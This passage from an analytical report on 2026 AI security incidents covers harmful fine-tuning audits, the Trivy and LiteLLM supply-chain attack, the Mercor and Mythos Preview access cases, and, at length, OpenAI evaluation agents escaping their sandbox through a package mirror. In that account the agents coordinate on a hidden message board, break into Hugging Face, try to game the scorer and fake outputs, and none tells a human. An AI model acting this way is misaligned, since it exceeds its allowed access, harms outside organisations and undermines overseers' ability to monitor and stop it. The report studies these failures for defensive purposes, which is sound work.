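Some of the false alarms were also partly right. A harmless dataset in a language with little training data had made the copy of the model trained on it refuse less reliably, and the agent noticed. Egler and colleagues counted this as an error because the customer meant no harm, though a provider might still want to know. Having a second agent review ten audits improved detection without false alarms. When the agents had access only to the data and the models, the detection rate rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, but this required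 many more audits.

Other researchers try to make the model itself resist harmful tuning. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind collapse if the attacker keeps training for long enough. The paper proposes a rival method, so this finding needs independent confirmation. *Safety at One Shot* instead presents a way to repair the model after tuning, and describes a persistent trade-off between safety, usefulness and cost.

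A provider can also vet customers and offer fine-tuning only to those it approves. This reduces the number of people who can try an attack and makes attacks easier to trace. There appears to be no published measurement of how much misuse vetting prevents, and measuring it would be hard because a provider cannot observe what rejected customers would have done. Vetting also does not prevent an honest customer from submitting a poisoned or unsuitable dataset.

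### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off existing organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 and can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

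OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice. Tessl, a software company, linked it to newer models that need less tuning. Security may have played a part, but the closure is not evidence that it did.

| Provider | Models customers can tune | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models | Existing active customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, among others | Restricted access for GPT-5, current customers for the GPT-4o models |
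| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others | Tuning jobs for 3.8 Flash run in US and EU regions |
| Amazon | Its own models, several open-weight models and Claude 3 Haiku | No newer Claude model on the July 2026 list |

In May 2026, Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to customers who meet its access requirements. With this method, the customer supplies a way to score answers instead of a set of example answers. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue training the older GPT-4o models.

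Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record the general release of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, and Google Cloud also offers reinforcement fine-tuning in preview. The November entries that launched three Gemini 4 models do not list tuning among the models' features. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes evaluation after training as optional for the customer, which leaves open whether Google runs its own safety test.

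AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, as the only Anthropic model that customers could tune. Amazon has also added open-weight models to another service, SageMaker AI, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

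Most of the models that providers offer for fine-tuning are smaller or older than their best, which limits what an attacker could gain from a copy with weakened safeguards. Closing a hosted fine-tuning service protects only models whose weights remain private. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves, without a provider screening the data or testing the result.

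## LiteLLM, Mercor and Mythos Preview: access through suppliers

A provider can screen the files that fine-tuning customers upload, but it also depends on suppliers whose software and staff already have access. Some write the software packages it installs, and others prepare its training data, test its models or run the programs its sales team uses. Three incidents in 2026 began with such suppliers.

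### A compromised security scanner

Trivy is an open-source program, maintained by Aqua Security, that searches software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their product, so it often runs on machines that also hold the credentials for publishing that product.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build process on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They took a privileged token, a credential that lets one program log in to another. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, which the attackers used to keep their access.

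On 19 March, the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on a companion tool that runs Trivy during a build. A version tag is a label that points to a particular copy of the code, and anyone with enough access can redirect it. Companies that requested a version they had used for years therefore received the attackers' code. The malware collected credentials and then let the normal scan run, so users saw the output they expected.

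GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua thinks the attackers may have locked these releases on purpose. The badge meant only that a release could no longer change, so a malicious release could also carry it.

Trivy's team contained the attack after about three hours. But on 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua found no sign that the attackers had reached its paid products, which it builds separately from GitHub. Those products take in new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

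### LiteLLM: stolen publishing credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI services through one interface. Its developers scanned it with Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, described three weaknesses in how the team built and published LiteLLM. Every step shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The team also had not pinned Trivy to one exact version, so a compromised version could run without anyone choosing to install it.

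The scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials. The attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. As in the SolarWinds attack, the source code was unchanged. But the LiteLLM attackers bypassed the project's release process, so anyone who compared the new package with the public source code could have seen the difference. The LiteLLM team later checked its older releases this way.

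Aqua had published guidance for Trivy users on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. LiteLLM's team could probably have prevented the releases by replacing its publishing credentials in that time. But a team that runs an unpinned scanner may not know which versions it has run, so it may not realise that a warning applies to it.

News reports give different dates for the attack. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives 27 March, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first malicious version to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The later date may come from a mix-up with Telnyx, a telephony package that, according to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign compromised on 27 March.

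The projects also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's notice gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. PyPI's staff quarantined the package, and they received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. The number of downloads also fits the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but people normally install LiteLLM only about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes. (As with the altered eWON files, the number of downloads probably overstates the number of victims.)

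FutureSearch, an outside company, was the first to alert PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the company found the malware because a fault in the code crashed one of its systems. A bug had also exposed TRITON. Without its fault, the LiteLLM malware might have stayed available for much longer.

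Users would have had trouble finding a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, because hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem and the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts. PyPI could still act because it controlled the package index independently of the project.

### Pins, delays and outbound controls

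PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Users were safe if they had pinned an earlier version or ran the project's official server image, a ready-made copy of the software with its packages pinned.

For everyone else, PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have kept the installer from using them. An AI company could apply the delay at its package mirror, which would protect every machine that gets its packages there.

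A cooldown also delays fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known flaws as well, and notes that two common update tools skip the delay for security fixes. PyPI relies partly on researchers who scan new packages for malware, but in this case users sent it 13 reports, and FutureSearch noticed the problem because it had run the package. If everyone used cooldowns, finding malware would depend more on those researchers.

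The malware gathered credentials for cloud accounts, databases and other systems, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Allowing outbound connections only to the AI services a company used would probably have stopped the credentials from leaving its network, much as a lack of internet access protected some SolarWinds customers. LiteLLM needs outside connections to work, but most users could list the few addresses it has to reach.

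LiteLLM's developers paused new releases and hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. On 30 March they published a clean version through a new build process. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and to replace the stored publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly. Separating the environments addresses the original failure more directly than using short-lived credentials, because a compromised scanner would no longer have access to publishing credentials.

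### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. At the end of March, Mercor became the first organisation to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks online attacks.

Mercor confirmed fairly little. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It also said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating.

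The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the samples are genuine, they show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had four terabytes, and an extortion gang has reason to exaggerate. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claims.

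It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. The malware in Trivy contained a label attributing it to another group, TeamPCP. Aqua accepts that the label could be false, but finds it plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. One group may therefore have stolen the credentials and another used them, though Mercor did not explain in its first statements how the attackers reached the data.

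For AI developers, the main concern was the information Mercor held about them. According to Nolan, there were unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Such a leak could be damaging even without model weights, because the instructions a developer gives to experts, and the examples the experts write, can reveal what the developer wants its next model to learn. RAND's 2026 framework for algorithmic insights is meant to protect this kind of know-how.

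Lapsus$ did not claim to have changed any data, but a customer that received data from Mercor during the breach would have had reason to compare it with an earlier copy to check for poisoning.

Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry also presents the exposure of customers' data as fact, which goes further than Mercor's own statement, so the entry is fairly weak evidence for both claims.

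### Mythos Preview: using a model without stealing it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Konrad, 2026, *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks*). The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies to let them strengthen their defences before a wider release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

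Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had seen. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. A live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview, but much weaker evidence of how the group gained access.

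One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* raised the possibility that the group could also use other unreleased models, but found no confirmed evidence of this. These early statements came before Anthropic had finished investigating.

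Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The group could send requests to a model running on machines it did not control, and whoever ran those machines could cut off the group's access. Nobody could do that to a thief who had the weights. Unauthorised use can still be dangerous. A few days of access might give someone a list of flaws in a hospital's software, which may be all they need to break in. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity work.

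The group could apparently still use the model when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic and its contractor had either not noticed the activity or noticed it and not stopped it. Valid credentials would have made the activity harder to spot, since an evaluator's requests are expected to be varied and unusual.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*) that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also argued that if users of an online forum could get in, China already had. The first point is reasonable, but the second is a guess, since the forum users had an insider's login and another intruder might not.

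#### The reported link to Mercor

The group still needed to find the model. Bloomberg reported that the group guessed its location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained in the Mercor breach. Quiroz-Gutierrez and SiliconANGLE relayed Bloomberg's account, so they don't independently support it. In the statements these outlets quoted, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating access through a vendor and did not mention Mercor.

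The link is plausible but unconfirmed. The timing allows it, since Lapsus$ had claimed the Mercor data about a week before the model's announcement. The link also matters less than the headlines might suggest, because the group still needed the contractor's credentials to get in after reportedly guessing where to look. Mercor has not been reported to be the vendor whose environment the group used.

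### Cathedral: the software around the model

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. They were testing Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers look for and report flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

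The agents got in through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for tasks such as administration and sales. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the researchers had seen some business contact details and basic user account records but had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

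The companies disagree about how hard the intrusion was. Cathedral said its agents had needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. Anthropic's own software would then have withstood Cathedral's attacks better than its suppliers' software did.

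Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Each company has a commercial interest in its version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that connected third-party software is difficult for every company.

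The weights appear to have been well separated from these business systems. But Slack messages about advanced models may contain algorithmic insights.

### What each supplier could reach

Security engineers try to give every person and program only the access its work requires, a principle called least privilege. The right-hand column below is a judgement based on each supplier's job, because the companies have not published their full permissions.

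| Supplier | Access it had | Access it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, in LiteLLM's build process | The code and the credentials for publishing releases | The code, and a current list of known flaws |
| LiteLLM, on a customer's machine | Often any credentials stored on that machine | Credentials for the AI services it contacted |
| Mercor | Reportedly, customers' datasets and details of secret projects | Instructions and data for work in progress |
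| Contractor testing Anthropic's models | A login that reportedly opened Mythos Preview to other people | Named testers' access to the models they were assessing |
| Anthropic's business software | A route to HR records and internal messages | Records for its own task, such as sales contacts |

The mismatch is clearest for Trivy because LiteLLM's team described what the scanner could access. A scanner needs to read code to find flaws, but it does not need to publish anything.

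Mercor is harder to assess because its contracts and storage arrangements are not public. It had to know what the customer wanted in order to produce training data, but it may have had less reason to keep finished datasets after delivery or to let one project's staff see another's files. A customer could limit the damage by sharing only what the current task requires and asking for deletion afterwards.

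The contractor's login may have been too broad in two ways. It worked for people other than the tester, which Anthropic could have made harder by accepting the login only from approved devices. If the group really had to guess where Mythos Preview was, the login may also have given access to a model that Anthropic had never assigned to that tester. Keeping a model's location secret adds little protection if the same credentials work at every location.

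Tighter permissions would have reduced the harm in these cases, but the work itself requires some exposure. Even a well-isolated copy of LiteLLM needs credentials for AI services, and a malicious release can steal them. A customer can make those credentials less valuable by capping their spending and making them expire quickly. Similarly, an evaluator needs to use a dangerous model to test it, so the developer has to monitor how the evaluator's account is used as well as who holds it.

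## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an evaluation that reached outside systems

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox found a way onto the internet through a package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to leave the sandbox. No outside attacker was involved, unlike in the Mythos Preview case, where forum users gained access through an evaluator's login.

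The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Two other accounts help to check it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew whose models were responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the models did and wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

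### The test and the package mirror

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task gives the model a program with a particular flaw, and the model must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without its production classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber requests. It also left out other safeguards that customers' versions have, such as detailed standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions.

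OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs. An agent is a single run of a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

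Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents got software packages from OpenAI's package mirror, which ran Artifactory, from the software company JFrog. The mirror had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Many training and evaluation workloads shared the mirror, and all logged in with the same credentials.

The mirror was therefore a trusted intermediary. OpenAI used outbound controls to stop the sandboxes from connecting to the internet but let the mirror through, assuming it would only fetch packages. Any agent that could make the mirror send a different request effectively had internet access. Agents could also leave files on the mirror for others to find. Wijk and colleagues understood that the software wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

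### Misuse of the mirror, April to July

As far as OpenAI has established, agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, a training task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed, but accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own, which turned the mirror into a message board. The shared credentials let agents write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

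By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the company's security response did not begin until a month later.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the mirror. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

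The agents' activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the mirror and took it down late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the mirror. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

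OpenAI says the leaders who handled this response did not know about the message board or its significance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. The repair dealt with a known software flaw and happened to wipe the board, but the mirror still linked the sandboxes to the internet. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the message board and the internet route were available, so wiping the board could not remove anything the model had learned from using them.

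### From the mirror to Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had started a new message board on the rebuilt mirror, this time without needing to log in. On 9 July, two agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly, so it used the mirror instead.

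The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal internal credentials, and that afternoon agents began running their own code on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrative access across several computing clusters.

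| Boundary | What was supposed to protect it | How the agents crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Between test runs | A separate sandbox for each agent | Shared messages and files through the mirror |
| Between a sandbox and its host | Isolation of the agent's code | Took control of the surrounding virtual machine |
| Between OpenAI's research network and the internet | Outbound controls, with an exception for the mirror | Sent requests through the mirror |
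| Between the public and users' accounts | Secret credentials | Used credentials already exposed online |
| Between uploaded data and Hugging Face's internal systems | Limits on what an uploaded dataset could do | Ran code on the servers that processed datasets |

Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they stopped. The remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

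### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine, took credentials for several internal services and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained a limited amount of private data, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to another cybersecurity benchmark.

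Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and it checked its published packages and found them clean. Other developers download and run these files, so a harmful change could have spread through Hugging Face much as the altered SolarWinds software spread through its update channel. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached the company's released software.

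The agents also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, according to an update to OpenAI's (2026) first disclosure. They used two of the accounts to relay traffic or store data and only read data from the other two. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had corrected its description of the role of Modal, a cloud company. The agents had broken into an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal itself.

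The incident also affected OpenAI's own systems, although the company reported no effect on customer data or products. The agents replaced a benchmark image cached in the mirror with an altered one, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a service that stored them. OpenAI did not report any theft of model weights.

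### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and it found the attack through a combination of signals. Its staff then wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

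When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving the mirror's credentials. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, which it had already done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations.

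OpenAI's first disclosure said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which gives the company more credit than the later timeline supports. A separate attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, which had found the address of OpenAI's mirror during its investigation.

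### Weak containment or misaligned models?

One explanation is that OpenAI's containment was too weak. The sandboxes relied on a mirror with undiscovered flaws, shared credentials and its own internet connection. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog released an update after the incident whose notes credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Some of these flaws may have been hard for people to find. But ExploitGym tests how well models exploit flaws, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the models to attack any software they could reach.

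The other explanation is misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something OpenAI did not want. The task instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and one wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" before deciding to continue. A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind this behaviour: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training probably strengthened some of them. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this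 kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could spend longer reasoning about a task were also more likely to join the board.

The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag alone, which means the test had a validity problem as well as a containment problem.

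OpenAI argues that misalignment and missing safeguards each contributed. In tests after the incident, it gave its models the standing instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is evidence that the set-up affected the models' behaviour, though it comes from OpenAI's own experiments. Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough. About 700 agents joined the attack, so a proportional reduction would leave about seven, and only one agent was needed to start the main message board.

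The company also says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' activity. That is much less helpful, because they would also have flagged the ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI could not have left the classifiers on and still measured what its models could do.

I think OpenAI is right that both causes mattered. If the mirror had offered no way out, the agents could have cheated only inside the test environment, and they would probably have left the mirror alone if they had stopped when their tasks proved impossible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems plausible, but shared credentials and an alert that did not stop the run are ordinary security failures, and a company can fix them without solving alignment.

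OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" is harder to accept because, although the scale was unusual, agents had been misusing the mirror since April, including in training tasks unrelated to hacking. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

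### What the outside researchers found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. Their findings support OpenAI's account of the models involved, the role of impossible tasks and the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

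In July, OpenAI said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% had this as their main motive, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough, because an AI model classified the motives and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully. In August, OpenAI moved closer to their view, saying that reasoning about the scorer had often kept the attack going.

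The two reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96, or about 7%, of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no sign that agents had altered earlier entries. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from these transcripts, but OpenAI's report does not explain the difference.

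The researchers found that very few agents, at most six, considered telling a person what was happening, and none did so. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. It could also give agents a simple way to report a problem during a test.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They said that, apart from omissions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and found that it often accepted the agents' point of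 view uncritically.

Their agreement with OpenAI is fairly good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July. It is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, because the researchers could not investigate the company's safeguards, response or planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI removed the mirror from its research sandboxes after the incident and announced several broader changes.

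| Failure | Remedy | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through the mirror | Limit outbound access to a few approved destinations and close indirect routes | In progress |
| Sandboxes relied on one poorly isolated service | Run risky code in virtual machines, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster | Required for high-risk code, with some upgrades unfinished |
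| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Monitor all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Staff needed hours to stop the runs | Build a company-wide tool for stopping evaluations by type | In development |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | Set clearer rules for raising concerns, stopping work and approving a restart | Partly in place |

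The separate layers of isolation address a weakness that the attack exposed. On 9 July, an agent controlled its virtual machine, but a network control outside it still blocked the agent's direct connection. An outer layer can therefore help after an inner one fails. But two layers offer much less protection if both make an exception for the same service, so OpenAI's promise to close indirect routes matters as much as the number of layers.

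A faster way to stop evaluations would have saved time on 19 July, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff chose to let the run continue. The new escalation rules come closer to fixing that mistake. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff had confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had been rated severe enough. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the report.

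Shutting down a model also depends on knowing where it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it later found another checkpoint from the family and shut that down on 29 July.

These changes have slowed OpenAI's research. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but there appears to be no published outside test of the new controls.

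### Would monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and they often wrote openly about what they were doing. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If OpenAI counts that as the breach, the alert would have come at least five hours before an agent shared the 14 stolen credentials. If it counts the breach from when agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, later that day, the alert might have come after the credentials were on the board. Either way, staff would have had enough time to stop the runs.

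During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, but detecting the next attack is harder than detecting one in hindsight. OpenAI has not published the monitoring system's false-alarm rate. Across tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate could produce more alerts than staff can check, as with the fine-tuning audits.

An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Even without monitoring the agents' reasoning in these evaluations, OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May, received an alert in June and found signs of a takeover of the mirror in July. The claim is therefore better evidence that OpenAI could have detected the attack than that OpenAI would have prevented it. The 30-minute rule makes monitoring more likely to work, because a serious alert now stops the run unless someone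 can show that the alert is false.

This monitoring will work only while models reveal their plans in their written reasoning. In July, agents discussed faking their transcripts but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Future models that expect someone to read their reasoning may be less open, so OpenAI will still need alarms that respond to actions, such as the network scan that its security tool detected on 27 June.

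## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: tests connected to the live internet

OpenAI's models had to break through a package mirror to reach the internet. In the tests that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed over the following two weeks, the models already had internet access. Anthropic's models were working in an outside company's test environment, which was online by mistake, and they were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, had given its agents access on purpose.

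In both cases, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. Like OpenAI, both organisations had switched off the models' cyber classifiers.

### Four incidents in a partner's environment

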